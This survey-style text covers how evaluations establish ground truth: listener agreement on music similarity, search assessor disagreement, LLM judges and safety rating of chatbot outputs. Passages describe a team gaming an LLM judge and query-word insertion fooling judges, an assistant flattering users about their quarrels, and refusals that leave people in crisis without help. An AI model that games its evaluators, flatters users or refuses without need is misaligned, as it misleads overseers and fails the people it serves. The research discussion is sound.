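Ellis and colleagues looked for a similar ceiling in their survey of artist similarity. For each starting artist, they tried the other artists at every position in a list and kept the single order that best fitted the answers already collected. They called this a "cheating" metric because it was fitted to the same answers it was tested on. It matched 88.2% of the judgements, although their table of results gives 85.0%. Each judgement compared the artist a respondent picked with one she passed over, so a random order would match about half.

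Ellis and colleagues took the result as a sign of good consistency. No single order could have agreed with so many listeners if they had constantly contradicted one another. By the reasoning in the ten-item example, 88.2% would correspond to an average split of about 88 to 12.

This only follows if different people often made the same comparisons. The site had collected about 138,000 judgements, but roughly 1.4 million different comparisons were possible (412 starting artists, each with about 83 others to put in order). Unless the answers were concentrated on a few artists, most of the comparisons people judged were judged only once, so nobody had the chance to contradict them. If only one person had answered a question about some artist, an order could have matched all nine of her comparisons even if she had picked at random. The 88.2% figure therefore probably overstates how much listeners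 agreed. Fitting the order to half the respondents and testing it on the other half would have given a fairer figure.

### How far listeners agree with each other and with themselves

The 2006 MIREX music-software contest provides more direct evidence, because three people rated each pair of songs. Six programs had each picked five songs as similar to each of 60 songs, and the raters scored how similar each pair sounded on a scale from 0 to 10. Flexer and Grill (2016), in *The Problem of Limited Inter-rater Agreement in Modelling Music Similarity*, found that one rater's scores explained only 16% of the variation in another's. When one rater gave a pair 9 or more, the other two gave it about 6.5 on average. When one gave it 1 or less, the others gave it almost 3.

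Flexer and Grill treat about 6.5 as an upper bound on any program's average score. The best program of 2009 reached it, and none scored higher in the contests up to 2014.

The bound is not strict, however, because it describes pairs that at least one rater found very similar, among those the programs of 2006 picked. A program could exceed it by finding pairs that everybody scores above 9, if the catalogue contains enough of them. The 2009 result may also have been partly luck, as Flexer and Grill acknowledge, since the same program averaged only about 5.6 over all its entries from 2009 to 2014. Low agreement makes progress harder to detect, but these results do not show that further progress is impossible.

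A researcher can find out how much of the disagreement is random by asking the same people again. Flexer, Lallai and Rašl (2021) did this in *On Evaluation of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement in Music Recommendation*, with participants of similar age and musical background who knew almost none of the songs. When the participants repeated the test two weeks later, they agreed with their own earlier ratings more than with other people's. Random errors alone would not produce this difference, because they would lower both kinds of agreement. Some of the disagreement must come from lasting differences between people, although these could include habits such as never giving a top score.

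Participants' moods affected how consistent their own judgements were. Participants agreed less with each other when all the songs came from a single genre, apparently because listeners rely on genre to judge similarity and have less to agree on when it doesn't vary.

### Asking about melody instead of similarity

Flexer and Grill recommend asking judges more specific questions. The 2006 contest had already provided some support for this, with a kappa of 0.21 for whether two songs sounded similar but 0.37 in a separate task about melodies.

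In *On the Human and Computer Alignment of Attribute-Based Music Matches*, Batlle-Roca, Choi and colleagues (2026) asked 83 experts to compare music clips by melody, harmony, rhythm, voice and timbre (the quality of the sound). Participants heard a short reference clip and two others, then said which of the two matched the reference in each attribute, or answered "neither". The 300 sets of clips received 1,105 evaluations.

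Agreement was highest for melody, with a kappa of about 0.60 on most kinds of clip. Kappa was between 0.32 and 0.47 for voice, and generally lower for harmony and timbre than for melody. The exception was a group of clips that the researchers had generated with an open AI model. Agreement on these was close to chance and people mostly answered "neither", which Batlle-Roca and colleagues attribute to audible faults in the clips.

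They conclude that people substantially agree when asked about separate attributes. The kappa values support this for melody, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they seem. Agreement averaged 77.3% across the sets of clips, apparently measured as the share of votes for the winning answer, with ties left out. Three people choosing at random among three answers would average about 71% on that measure.

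The improvement over the 2006 contest may also have other causes. Most of the human-made pairs were cover versions or suspected cases of plagiarism, so they had strong similarities. The participants were experts, and the researchers excluded those who did badly on easy control questions. Batlle-Roca and colleagues warn that the results may not hold for songs paired at random. A fair test would have the same people judge the same pairs once for overall similarity and once for each attribute.

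More specific questions may also change what the evaluation measures. A developer who wants songs that feel right together still has to decide how to weigh melody against rhythm, and listeners may disagree about that as much as they did about overall similarity.

### Different labels, same order of systems

An evaluator who only wants to rank systems may be able to tolerate a lot of disagreement. Voorhees (1998) tested this at TREC, a series of search evaluations. Each topic had one primary assessor, and two more assessors rejudged a sample of its documents. The primary assessor and a second assessor agreed on only 42% to 49% of the sampled documents that at least one of them called relevant. The sample contained an unusually large share of relevant documents, and *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* estimates the figure for the whole set at 30% to 35%.

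The systems nevertheless stayed in much the same order whoever judged the documents. Slides from NIST, the American standards institute where Voorhees worked, give an average tau of 0.938 between the rankings. For the 33 systems in that year's main task, this means about 16 of the 528 pairs swapped order. The result was similar for other queries, evaluation measures and types of assessor. Parry and colleagues list a slightly lower tau, 0.890, for Voorhees's work.

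A little algebra shows why the order can survive. Suppose that the first assessor calls a share x of a system's results relevant. The second assessor rejects a share a of these, and accepts a share b of the ones that the first rejected. The system's score under the second assessor is:

new score = x(1 − a) + (1 − x)b = b + x(1 − a − b)

If a and b are the same for every system and add up to less than 1, a system with a higher x always has a higher new score. The table of relevance judgements above gives a = 4.0 / 8.2 = 0.49 and b = 4.8 / 91.8 = 0.05. The next table applies these rates to two invented systems.

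| | System X | System Y |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant results, first assessor | 60% | 50% |
| Second assessor, same rates for both systems | 33% | 28% |
| Second assessor, but rejecting 60% of X's relevant results | 26% | 28% |

In the second row, X still wins, but its lead has halved, so the evaluator would need more queries to be sure of it. In the last row, the second assessor objects to X's results more often than to Y's, and Y wins. Perhaps X returns more passages that make sense only in context, and this assessor wants passages that stand alone. Disagreement changes the order of systems when assessors disagree about a trait that is more common in one system's results than in the other's.

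The rates are never exactly equal in practice. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* found a strong link between how highly systems ranked a document and how likely assessors were to disagree about it. It also describes simulations by Carterette and Soboroff in which overly generous assessors disrupted the ranking of systems but overly strict ones did not. Most documents are irrelevant, so wrongly accepting even a small share of them adds many wrong labels. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (2026) cites the same simulations as evidence that systematic errors can change the ranking of systems even when agreement on labels is high.

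Parry and colleagues repeated Voorhees's test on a modern collection with short passages and no description of what the searcher wanted. Agreement on labels was low, but tau was still 0.897, or 0.879 when they used only the new raters' labels. Traditional keyword systems mostly kept their ranks. The biggest changes were among systems that used an LLM to rank results or had learned from one that did, some of which fell significantly.

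Researchers have for years used this collection to choose between designs, so Parry and colleagues suspect that some newer systems have adapted to the original raters' opinions. The output of some LLM-based systems also depends on the order in which they receive the passages, which could explain part of the change in results.

The new raters' labels provide a ceiling of the kind calculated earlier. Parry and colleagues ranked the passages by these labels and scored that ranking against the original labels. The ranking scored at most 0.81 out of 1, while the best systems score between 0.78 and 0.80. A future system that scores well above 0.81 may have learned the original raters' quirks instead of getting better at search.

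A high tau between two sets of raters is reassuring only if there are enough systems. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) notes that in a comparison of nine systems, the ranking statistic alone could not distinguish random from systematic disagreement. An evaluator can check for systematic disagreement more directly by calculating a and b separately for each system. If one system's rates stand out, she should read the results that the raters disagreed about before trusting its rank.

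### Alternatives to the majority vote

Most evaluations combine several raters' answers into one label by majority vote. This works well when the outvoted raters made careless mistakes, but it also discards the views of those who disagreed for other reasons.

The simplest alternative is to keep all the votes. A program then has to predict how people will split, and the evaluator can score its predictions with this formula:

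error = −(share who said yes × log(predicted share) + share who said no × log(1 − predicted share))

For an item on which people split 60 to 40, a prediction of 60% has an error of 0.67 and a prediction of 99% has an error of 1.85. This penalizes the program for being certain where people are divided. The main objection is that the votes include mistakes as well as opinions. If the 40% said no because they misread the question, the program minimizes its error by reproducing their misreading. Small panels also make the split unreliable. If an item divides the population evenly, three raters will all agree a quarter of the time.

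Modelling each rater is a way to separate mistakes and habits from the answer. For scores, a simple model is:

score = quality of the item + leniency of the rater + random error

If a strict rater gives everything two points less than her colleagues, the model adds the two points back. For labels, a similar model estimates how often each rater is wrong and gives more weight to the reliable ones. But this model isn't given the correct answers, so it infers them largely from what most raters say. It can therefore treat a consistent minority view as carelessness. If a specialist notices an error that four other raters miss, the model will also count her as less reliable and give her less weight the next time.

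*Jury learning*, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. A model learns from past labels how each rater tends to judge. The developer chooses the makeup of a jury, and the model predicts how such jurors would vote on a new item. Suppose that 70% of musicians and 40% of other listeners would call two songs similar. A jury with equal numbers of each would be 55% in favour, but one with three other listeners for every musician would be 47.5% in favour, which would change the verdict. An ordinary majority vote also depends on the mix of raters, but that mix often depends only on who signed up.

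The drawback is that the jurors never see the item. The model's predictions are likely to be least accurate for groups that supplied the fewest labels, so a developer could give a small group half the seats and still misrepresent its members' views. The developer also chooses the jury, which matters a great deal for questions such as safety, where ratings can vary between demographic groups.

Personalised ground truth avoids that choice by treating each person's own judgement as correct for that person. The MovieLens watchlist study, for example, scored each participant's recommendations against her own answers. The 78% ceiling no longer applies, because the program can give different people different answers. The limit is instead how consistently each person answers, and in the music studies people were more consistent with themselves than with each other.

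Using each person's own judgements as the standard suits films and songs, but it leaves the evaluator no grounds for saying that someone is wrong. The people who took a flattering assistant's advice about their quarrels rated it highly, so this standard would have counted the advice as correct for each of them. It also can't help when everyone has to get the same answer, as when a developer must choose one rule for how an assistant responds to questions about drug doses.

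## Language models as judges in place of people

If each person's own judgement is the ground truth, an evaluator has to collect new judgements from every user. In the MovieLens watchlist study, each participant spent nearly four hours giving theirs. An LLM judge, a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs in place of a person, is much faster and can cost less. In *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment*, Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues (2023) paid about one US cent per label to have GPT-3.5 grade search results, while human labels had cost 25 cents each on a similar task. The LLM's labels are only a proxy for human judgements, so an evaluator needs to know how closely they match the judgements of the people whose opinion she wants.

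### How a judge works

The developer writes a prompt with instructions, a scale and blanks for the material to be judged. A program fills in the blanks, sends the prompt to the model and reads the score from its reply. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) used UMBRELA, an open-source copy of Bing's judge. Its prompt contains a query and a passage, and defines four grades, from 0 (the passage has nothing to do with the query) to 3 (the passage is devoted to the query and answers it). It also includes instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage fits and how trustworthy it is.

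A language model that judges recommendations needs a profile of the user, such as a list of films she has rated. One that judges assistants often compares two answers to the same request. Some models favour an answer because of its position, so careful developers run each comparison in both orders. Repeated runs show how stable the verdicts are. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes research in which a model graded several documents in one prompt, and the relevance of earlier documents affected the grades of later ones.

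### Predicting what 51 people wanted to watch

In *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025), Penha, Petrov and colleagues at Spotify tested whether GPT-5 could predict the answers of the 51 MovieLens participants.

They first measured what share of recommendations had a label in a conventional test, using the latest fifth of each user's logged ratings as the test data. For seven algorithms that had contributed films to the participants' pool, an average of 8% of the top 100 recommendations had a label. With the participants' commissioned judgements, 60% did. For seven algorithms that had not contributed, the figures were 5% and 45%. The two tests ranked the algorithms very differently, with a tau of 0.33.

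GPT-5 then received details of a film, including its title, genres, plot summary and cast, and the same details for up to 1,000 films from the participant's history. It had to give a reason and a score from 0 to 7 for the participant's interest in watching the film. The researchers ran each experiment three times and averaged the results.

The table shows label-level agreement, measured as how often GPT-5 ranked a film that a participant had some interest in above one that she had no interest in.

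| Information about each film | Same order | Tie | Opposite order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title only | 54.8% | 26.1% | 19.1% |
| Title and languages | 57.3% | 23.6% | 19.1% |
| All details | 56.0% | 26.1% | 17.9% |
| All details, with eleven separate scores added up | 69.3% | 3.3% | 27.4% |

Excluding ties, GPT-5 got 76% of pairs right when given all the details about the films and 74% when given only the titles. The extra metadata may have helped so little because the model already knew a good deal about many of the films. Longer viewing histories increased agreement and reduced reversals. Agreement was lower when the participant's interest in the two films was more similar.

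In the last row, GPT-5 scored qualities such as tone, pacing and cast separately, and the researchers added up the scores. Compared with the row above, this mostly broke ties, and did so only slightly better than chance. The share of pairs in the right order rose by 13 percentage points, but the share in the wrong order also rose by nearly 10.

System-level agreement was much higher. The researchers ranked 14 algorithms by GPT-5's labels and again by the participants' own. The correlation between the two rankings (tau) was 0.56 with 10 predictions per participant, 0.73 with 50, 0.87 with 100 and 0.84 with 200. Two of the algorithms had identical label coverage in both tests, so they probably produced the same lists and tied. That would leave 90 pairs of algorithms to compare. The two rankings would then disagree on six pairs at a tau of 0.87 and seven at 0.84.

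This is far better than the log-based test's 0.33, though slightly below the usual threshold of 0.9. However, GPT-5 labelled only films that the participants had also judged, and both rankings counted every other film as uninteresting, which would make the rankings more alike. The experiment therefore didn't test the main attraction of an LLM judge, its ability to label any film an algorithm recommends. GPT-5 was also given each film's number of ratings, which could reintroduce popularity bias. Penha and colleagues estimate that an LLM judge would cost about a tenth as much as the human judgements, but they based this on a smaller model and a history of 100 films.

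### Choosing a podcast recommender

Spotify also used an LLM judge over four months of work on a podcast recommender. For 100 users, the judge scored each version's top five recommendations on topic, hosts and guests, style and tone, and gave an overall score. Its ranking of the versions differed greatly from the log-based ranking. Twenty employees then compared two of the versions, the second of which corrected for popularity bias.

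| Criterion | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log-based test | 0.512 | 0.295 |
| LLM judge | 0.734 | 0.890 |
| Employees' preference | 0.286 | 0.524 |

The employees agreed with the judge overall, but this is weak evidence. If each made about one comparison, the result was roughly 11 votes to 6, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about a third of the time. With only two versions, a judge choosing at random would match the employees' overall preference half the time. Penha and colleagues give no results from a live test with listeners.

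In *Navigating the Evaluation Funnel to Optimize Iteration Speed for Recommender Systems*, Schultzberg and Ottens (2024), who work on search at Spotify, recommend using quick tests to discard weak ideas before a live test. These tests can use click logs, human raters and LLMs. The live test should catch a bad version that an LLM judge lets through, but a good version that the judge rejects gets no later test, so a team should occasionally show people a rejected version.

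### Poor labels and a good ranking

Faggioli and colleagues found an even wider gap between agreement on individual labels and agreement on system rankings. GPT-3.5's labels had a kappa of only 0.26 with those of trained assessors, compared with 0.52 between two kinds of human judgement in a similar experiment. Yet *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment* (Clarke and Dietz, 2024) reports a tau of 0.86 between the system rankings based on the two sets of labels.

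The published counts help explain this. GPT-3.5 rejected 58% of the passages that the assessors called relevant, and accepted 17% of those they called irrelevant. If these rates were the same for every system, the formula for a second assessor's score would give:

judge's score = 17 + 0.25 × human score

Both scores are percentages of results judged relevant. As with two human assessors, the order stays the same but the gaps between systems shrink, here to a quarter of their size. The table applies the formula to ten invented systems. In the last column, the judge also gives C two extra points, perhaps because C uses a language model similar to the judge.

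| System | Human score | Judge, same error rates | Judge, with a bonus for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 34.5 | 34.5 |
| B | 68 | 34.0 | 34.0 |
| C | 66 | 33.5 | 35.5 |
| D | 50 | 29.5 | 29.5 |
| E to J | 45 down to 20 | 28.3 down to 22.0 | 28.3 down to 22.0 |

With the bonus, the judge reverses only two of the 45 pairs, so tau is 0.91 and the judge passes the usual test. But tau among the top three systems is −0.33, and a developer who trusts the judge will release the third-best system. The two-point bonus is enough to put C first because, without it, the judge's scores place C only one point behind instead of four. The same bonus would not have lifted D past C.

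Upadhyay and colleagues compared UMBRELA's labels with those of NIST's assessors for 77 sets of results from the 2024 TREC search evaluation and found a tau of 0.89. They concluded that UMBRELA could replace people for ranking systems in this kind of evaluation. When Clarke and Dietz looked only at the 20 systems ranked highest by the human assessors, tau fell to 0.51. The top system by UMBRELA's labels was fifth by the assessors' labels, and the assessors' top system was sixth by UMBRELA's.

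Some of this drop is inevitable, because systems of similar quality are harder for anyone to rank. The assessors had also judged only 27 queries. A second panel's ranking of the top 20 might have differed from the first panel's nearly as much as UMBRELA's did, but Upadhyay and colleagues lacked the time and money to recruit one. The low tau is a good reason not to use UMBRELA to choose the best system, but it doesn't show how much better other people would have done. The problem doesn't arise every time. In the Spotify study, a version of tau that gives more weight to the best systems reached 0.94.

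Agreement was also much lower when Upadhyay and colleagues ranked the systems separately for each query, with an average tau of 0.55. A developer therefore has less reason to trust the judge for finding which kinds of query a system handles badly than for ranking systems overall.

### The case against replacing people

A program that grades passages for relevance can also rank them, so a developer can build the judge into the system that it will later score. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by re-sorting the TREC systems' results according to UMBRELA's grades. The results improved by human standards, so developers have a legitimate reason to do the same. But UMBRELA then agreed much less with human assessors about which systems were better. Among the top 60 systems, Kendall's tau between its ranking of the systems and the human one fell from 0.84 to 0.63, and among the top five it was −0.40.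 Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 with UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 with human ones.

The simulation is an extreme case because it re-sorted the systems with the same grades later used to score them. A system built on a different model would share fewer of the judge's mistakes.

In *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, Soboroff (2024) argues against using LLMs as judges because an answer key limits what an evaluation can measure. If a system finds a relevant passage that the key marks as irrelevant, it loses credit. Soboroff accepts that keys written by people have the same limit, but they at least make human performance the ideal. With an LLM's key, the ideal is the performance of a model that newer systems may already have surpassed.

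A ceiling can still leave systems in the right order. Suppose a judge labels 80% of documents correctly. A perfect system matches its labels 80% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's, matches them 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), so the perfect system still ranks higher. The ceiling does most harm when some of the systems share the judge's mistakes. A copy of the judge, for example, matches every label and scores above the perfect system, despite being wrong about 20% of the documents.

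Developers can also exploit a judge on purpose. Clarke's team entered a system at TREC that gathered the top results of 15 preliminary searches and had GPT-4o grade and compare them. The system ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by human labels. The team used a published prompt other than UMBRELA's, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have prevented this. An author who wants a page to rank well may be able to fool a judge without using a model. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* describes a study in which most LLMs were somewhat prone to call irrelevant passages relevant after the researchers inserted query words at random.

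### Replies from the defenders

Faggioli and colleagues argue both sides. One answer to circularity is that a judge can be too large and slow for a live search engine, or can combine several models. It can also have information that the systems lack, such as a list of facts that a good answer should contain. Soboroff allows for this too, and would accept a judge trained on human judgements of the same queries. But Faggioli and colleagues point out that if people have to write the list, the evaluation still depends on people, and if a program can compile it, a search system can too.

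Defenders also argue that human labels are a flawed standard. For the query "why are cancer rates higher on the east coast", a NIST assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA labelled it irrelevant, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with that label. But UMBRELA was generally more lenient than the assessors, often because it drew inferences that they would have considered unwarranted. LLMs also don't get bored, can work in many languages and can label far more queries, which reduces the effect of chance on a ranking. UMBRELA covered all 301 queries at TREC.

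Bing's experience is probably the defenders' best evidence. Thomas and colleagues chose their prompt by how well its labels matched feedback from real searchers, and the LLM then matched the searchers better than hired labellers did. This is a strong argument for replacing the labellers, but it doesn't show that Bing could do without the searchers' feedback. The company still regularly compares the LLM's labels with those of trained assessors.

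### Judges of assistants

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 LLM judges from nine providers. On MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between assistants' answers that human experts had also judged, the LLM judges agreed with the experts 79% to 85% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51.

Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between agreement and kappa to agreement by chance. This is probably only part of the reason, because 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70 if the two verdicts were equally common. The 85% figure excludes comparisons that the experts called a tie, while kappa apparently includes them. If so, the judges were fairly good at choosing the better answer when the experts saw a difference, but poor at recognising ties.

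A judge that suits one purpose may be a bad choice for another. Llama 3.3 70B came fifth on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, whose 350 items cover subjects such as mathematics and coding and have objectively correct verdicts. The judges' scores were close together on MT-Bench, but their kappa on JudgeBench ranged from 0.27 to 0.88. A team that needs a judge to catch errors should therefore test how well it catches them. Neither test measures whether a judge can predict what the person who asked a question will think of the answer.

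Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave nearly the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, but both were strongly biased by position. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 62%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro showed almost no bias. Counting a comparison as a tie when the verdict changes with the order removes much of the problem, but leaves fewer comparisons with a winner.

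The evidence on whether length affects language models' verdicts is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation (at most 0.01) between the difference in two answers' lengths and the verdict. But *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) found that judges of search results responded to a passage's length even when its meaning stayed the same. The two studies used different tasks and methods. A correlation across ordinary answers can hide a bias if longer answers also tend to have more faults, whereas rewriting one passage at different lengths isolates the effect of length.

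Judges may also favour text from their own model or its relatives. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) lists this self-preference among the biases Zheng and colleagues reported when introducing MT-Bench. In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026), judges built from programs that re-sort search results rated their own program highest, then others from the same family. But a preliminary experiment in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* found no evidence that judges treated AI-generated text differently, and Norman and colleagues tested only for position and length biases. It is therefore unclear how strongly the newest judges favour their own answers.

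Measuring a judge's self-preference requires people to judge the same answers. If a judge picks its own model's answers 60% of the time, those answers may be better. But if people who don't know which model wrote which answer pick them only 50% of the time, the judge has a bias of ten percentage points. Valence, a company that offers AI coaching at work, found that its judge rated the coaching as more effective than human assessors did. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company now uses different models to write and to score the conversations, and calibrates the scores against human labels.

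### What people still need to check

A team that uses an LLM judge should keep collecting human labels for:

- new requests that the judge's developers could not have used in training, labelled by users for questions of taste and by specialists for questions of fact
- the two or three best systems, where a small bias can change the winner
- any system that shares a model family with the judge, or whose developers have used the judge's scores
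- systems of a new kind, because agreement on older ones may not carry over
- a fixed set of outputs that the team scores again whenever the judge's model changes, since providers can update or withdraw models without notice

A small sample is not enough when two assistants perform similarly. Suppose the judge wrongly approves 20% of one assistant's bad answers and 10% of the other's. With 100 bad answers from each, the estimated difference has a standard error of 5 points, so the team would miss the bias about half the time. With 400 from each, the team would nearly always detect it.

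People checking an LLM judge should not see its verdicts first. Dietz and colleagues cite experiments in which assessors who saw an LLM's answer tended to adopt it even when it was clearly wrong. In the TREC data, the average tau with UMBRELA on individual queries was 0.72 when NIST's assessors could see its grades and 0.62 when they saw the passages it had accepted but not the grades. This is weak evidence of the same effect, because the two conditions used different queries. If a team wants people to review the judge's labels, Dietz and colleagues suggest planting some wrong ones and rewarding reviewers who find them.

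Some tasks need much less checking. To test its search system, the design-software company Canva has an LLM generate a document, similar documents and a query from someone trying to find the first document again. The right answer is known from the start, so Canva uses no human judges at this stage. The search system also contains no LLM that could share the generator's quirks. Canva still tests promising changes on real users, because the generated queries may not resemble what they type.

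## Safety judgements and the choice of who decides

Users' approval and behaviour are much weaker guides for outputs that could do harm than for films or search results. If Canva's search returns the wrong document, the user can search again, but someone who takes the wrong dose of a drug on an assistant's advice may not be able to undo the harm.

Users may approve of an output that harms them, like the people who trusted a flattering assistant's view of their own quarrels. The output may also harm someone else. For example, a man who asks for help finding his former partner's new address may be delighted with an accurate answer, but she has no opportunity to rate it.

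Serious cases are also rare in behavioural data. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that, in a given week, 0.15% of active users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose 100,000 people try a new version while another 100,000 keep the old one, each person gives one rating, and 80% normally approve. If every user of the new version with signs of suicidal planning switched from approval to disapproval, its approval rate would fall by only 0.15 percentage points. The difference between the two groups' approval rates has a standard error of about 0.18 points, so the test would probably miss the change.

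For this reason, OpenAI also tests its models on difficult conversations chosen because they are likely to produce bad replies. Finding such conversations in ordinary traffic is harder, and the company compares it to screening for a rare disease. It estimates that 0.05% of messages, or 500 in a million, contain signs of suicidal thoughts. A detector that caught 99% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would find 495 of the 500 but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in twenty flagged messages would be a real case.

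### When to treat an output as unsafe

Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on what each kind of error costs. Let p be the probability that an output would do harm, F the cost of a false alarm (treating a harmless output as unsafe) and M the cost of a miss (letting a harmful one through). The expected costs of the two decisions are:

cost of treating it as unsafe = (1 − p) × F

cost of treating it as safe = p × M

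Treating the output as unsafe is cheaper when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9), or 10%. If a miss is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

Suppose 80% of raters call an output safe, 20% call it unsafe, and the true chance of harm is also 20%. If blocking a safe output has a loss of 1 (F) and allowing a harmful one has a loss of 9 (M), the expected loss is 1.8 for allowing the output and 0.8 for blocking it. The output therefore fails even though most raters call it safe.

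The harm from flagging depends on what the developer does with an output or message that crosses the threshold. Adding a helpline number to a reply does very little harm to a user who is not in danger, so it can make sense even if only one flagged message in twenty comes from someone who is. Ending the conversation does much more harm. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues point out that a refusal can feel dismissive to someone in distress and leave a person in crisis without help. A developer who assumes refusals are harmless will set the threshold too low.

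### Why a share of raters is not a probability of harm

The example assumed that the 20% was a probability. But a rater votes "unsafe" when she thinks the risk is higher than she would accept. Suppose ten raters all think a reply has a 15% chance of doing harm. Four of them would accept a risk of up to 10%, and six up to 20%, so 40% of them vote "unsafe". On a panel whose members would all accept 20%, nobody would vote "unsafe", although the reply and its risk are the same.

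The share of raters who object also depends on what they know. If an answer recommends ten times the correct dose of a drug and one rater in ten is a pharmacist, perhaps only the pharmacists will object. The share would then be 10%, even though the advice may be almost certain to harm anyone who follows it.

Even if raters' errors are independent, the probability that an output is harmful, given their ratings, depends on how common harmful outputs are. In the invented example below, five raters judge each output, and each rater flags 60% of harmful outputs and 10% of harmless ones. The last two columns show the probability that the output is harmful.

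| Raters who say "unsafe" | Share | If 2% of outputs are harmful | If 30% of outputs are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 0% | 0.04% | 0.7% |
| 1 of 5 | 20% | 0.5% | 9% |
| 2 of 5 | 40% | 6% | 58% |
| 3 of 5 | 60% | 47% | 95% |

With a threshold of 10%, two votes out of five are enough to block an output in a set of difficult test cases, where harmful outputs are common, but two votes are not enough in ordinary traffic. To use votes this way, an evaluator needs a sample of outputs whose effects she knows, so that she can measure how often harm follows each pattern of votes.

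When the harm is the reaction itself, the share of raters who report it is close to the probability that it will occur. If 20% of a representative sample of readers find a joke offensive, a randomly chosen reader has about a 20% chance of being offended. The evaluator still has to decide how much that offence matters.

### Who calls a conversation unsafe

The share also depends on who the raters are. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) collected far more ratings per conversation than the usual three to five, to compare groups of raters. The conversations came from people trying to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. In one set, 123 American raters each judged all 350 conversations, and the researchers removed 19 raters for careless work, leaving 104. A second set had 990 conversations and 173 raters from India and the United States, with 60 to 70 ratings per conversation.

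Trust and safety specialists also labelled the 350 conversations, and their labels differed from the raters' majority vote on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the specialist said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse was true.

The voting rule may explain part of this gap. A conversation that 45% of the raters called unsafe would count as safe, and a specialist who considers a miss much worse than a false alarm would reasonably disagree with that label. Aroyo and colleagues published the individual votes, so other researchers can check how much of the gap disappears at a lower cut-off.

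A lower cut-off would also make the results noisier. A rater's overall verdict was "unsafe" if she answered "yes" to any of 16 questions. If she gave a mistaken "yes" to each question 2% of the time, she would call 28% of harmless conversations unsafe. The questions ranged from immediate physical harm to the promotion of brands, and a "yes" to any of them counted the same. The answers to the separate questions are therefore more useful than the overall verdict for a decision about harm.

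A follow-up analysis, *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), found that younger raters were more likely to call conversations unsafe. Ratings differed by ethnicity only in combination with other factors, such as gender or the severity of the conversation. For instance, South Asian women were more likely than White raters to call a conversation unsafe, and East Asian women were less likely. However, the model that included these combinations predicted ratings about as well as the simpler one without them, so the differences by ethnicity are less certain than the effect of age.

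### Images that policy raters let through

*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to images. Its dataset, DIVE, contains 1,000 prompts, each paired with an image that a model generated from it. The 637 raters came from 30 groups of similar size, one for each combination of two genders, three age bands and five ethnicities. Each pair received at least 20 to 30 ratings. Raters scored how harmful they found each pair, and how harmful they thought others would find it, on a five-point scale.

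The table shows how likely a rater from the first group was to give a higher harm score than one from the second, where 50% means no difference.

| Groups compared | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women and men | 55% | 52% |
| Black and White raters | 57% | 53% |
| Ages 18–27 and 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

These differences are small, and a rater's group does little to predict her answer to a particular image, but they can still change verdicts near the cut-off. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for pairs that one group would usually flag and everyone else would usually pass. Of the 450 pairs about bias, South Asian, Latinx and Black raters each flagged between 24 and 28 (about 6%) that the other raters passed. An evaluator who recruited no one from these groups would probably not know that she had missed these pairs.

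The researchers also compared DIVE's raters with five "policy raters", whom an earlier project had trained to apply safety guidelines. The policy raters missed many of the bias cases that DIVE's raters considered harmful, but they missed far fewer of the explicit and violent cases.

The way the researchers chose the pairs probably exaggerates these misses. They preferred pairs whose six votes were evenly split, with one vote from the person who had submitted the pair as unsafe and five from the policy raters. In an even split, only two of the five policy raters had called the pair unsafe, so the selection favoured pairs that most of them had passed. Two automated classifiers, which had no part in the selection, also missed many bias cases. This suggests the weakness is real, though perhaps smaller than measured.

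Counting these cases as misses also assumes that DIVE's raters were right. Their combined score used the higher of each rater's two answers, so an image could count as harmful because raters expected it to upset others. Nobody recorded the policy raters' backgrounds, so the effect of their training cannot be separated from the effect of their backgrounds.

### Differences between cultures

Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched major conferences for safety datasets that recorded both raters' demographics and some information about their country. The search produced 1,062 candidates, but they found only eight that qualified. They assigned each rater to a cultural zone on a map drawn from the World Values Survey. The map places countries by how traditional or secular their people's values are and how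 much they emphasise survival or self-expression. The Philippines, for example, is in the same zone as Guatemala.

Their model separates a rater's culture from her individual habits and from the content of the item:

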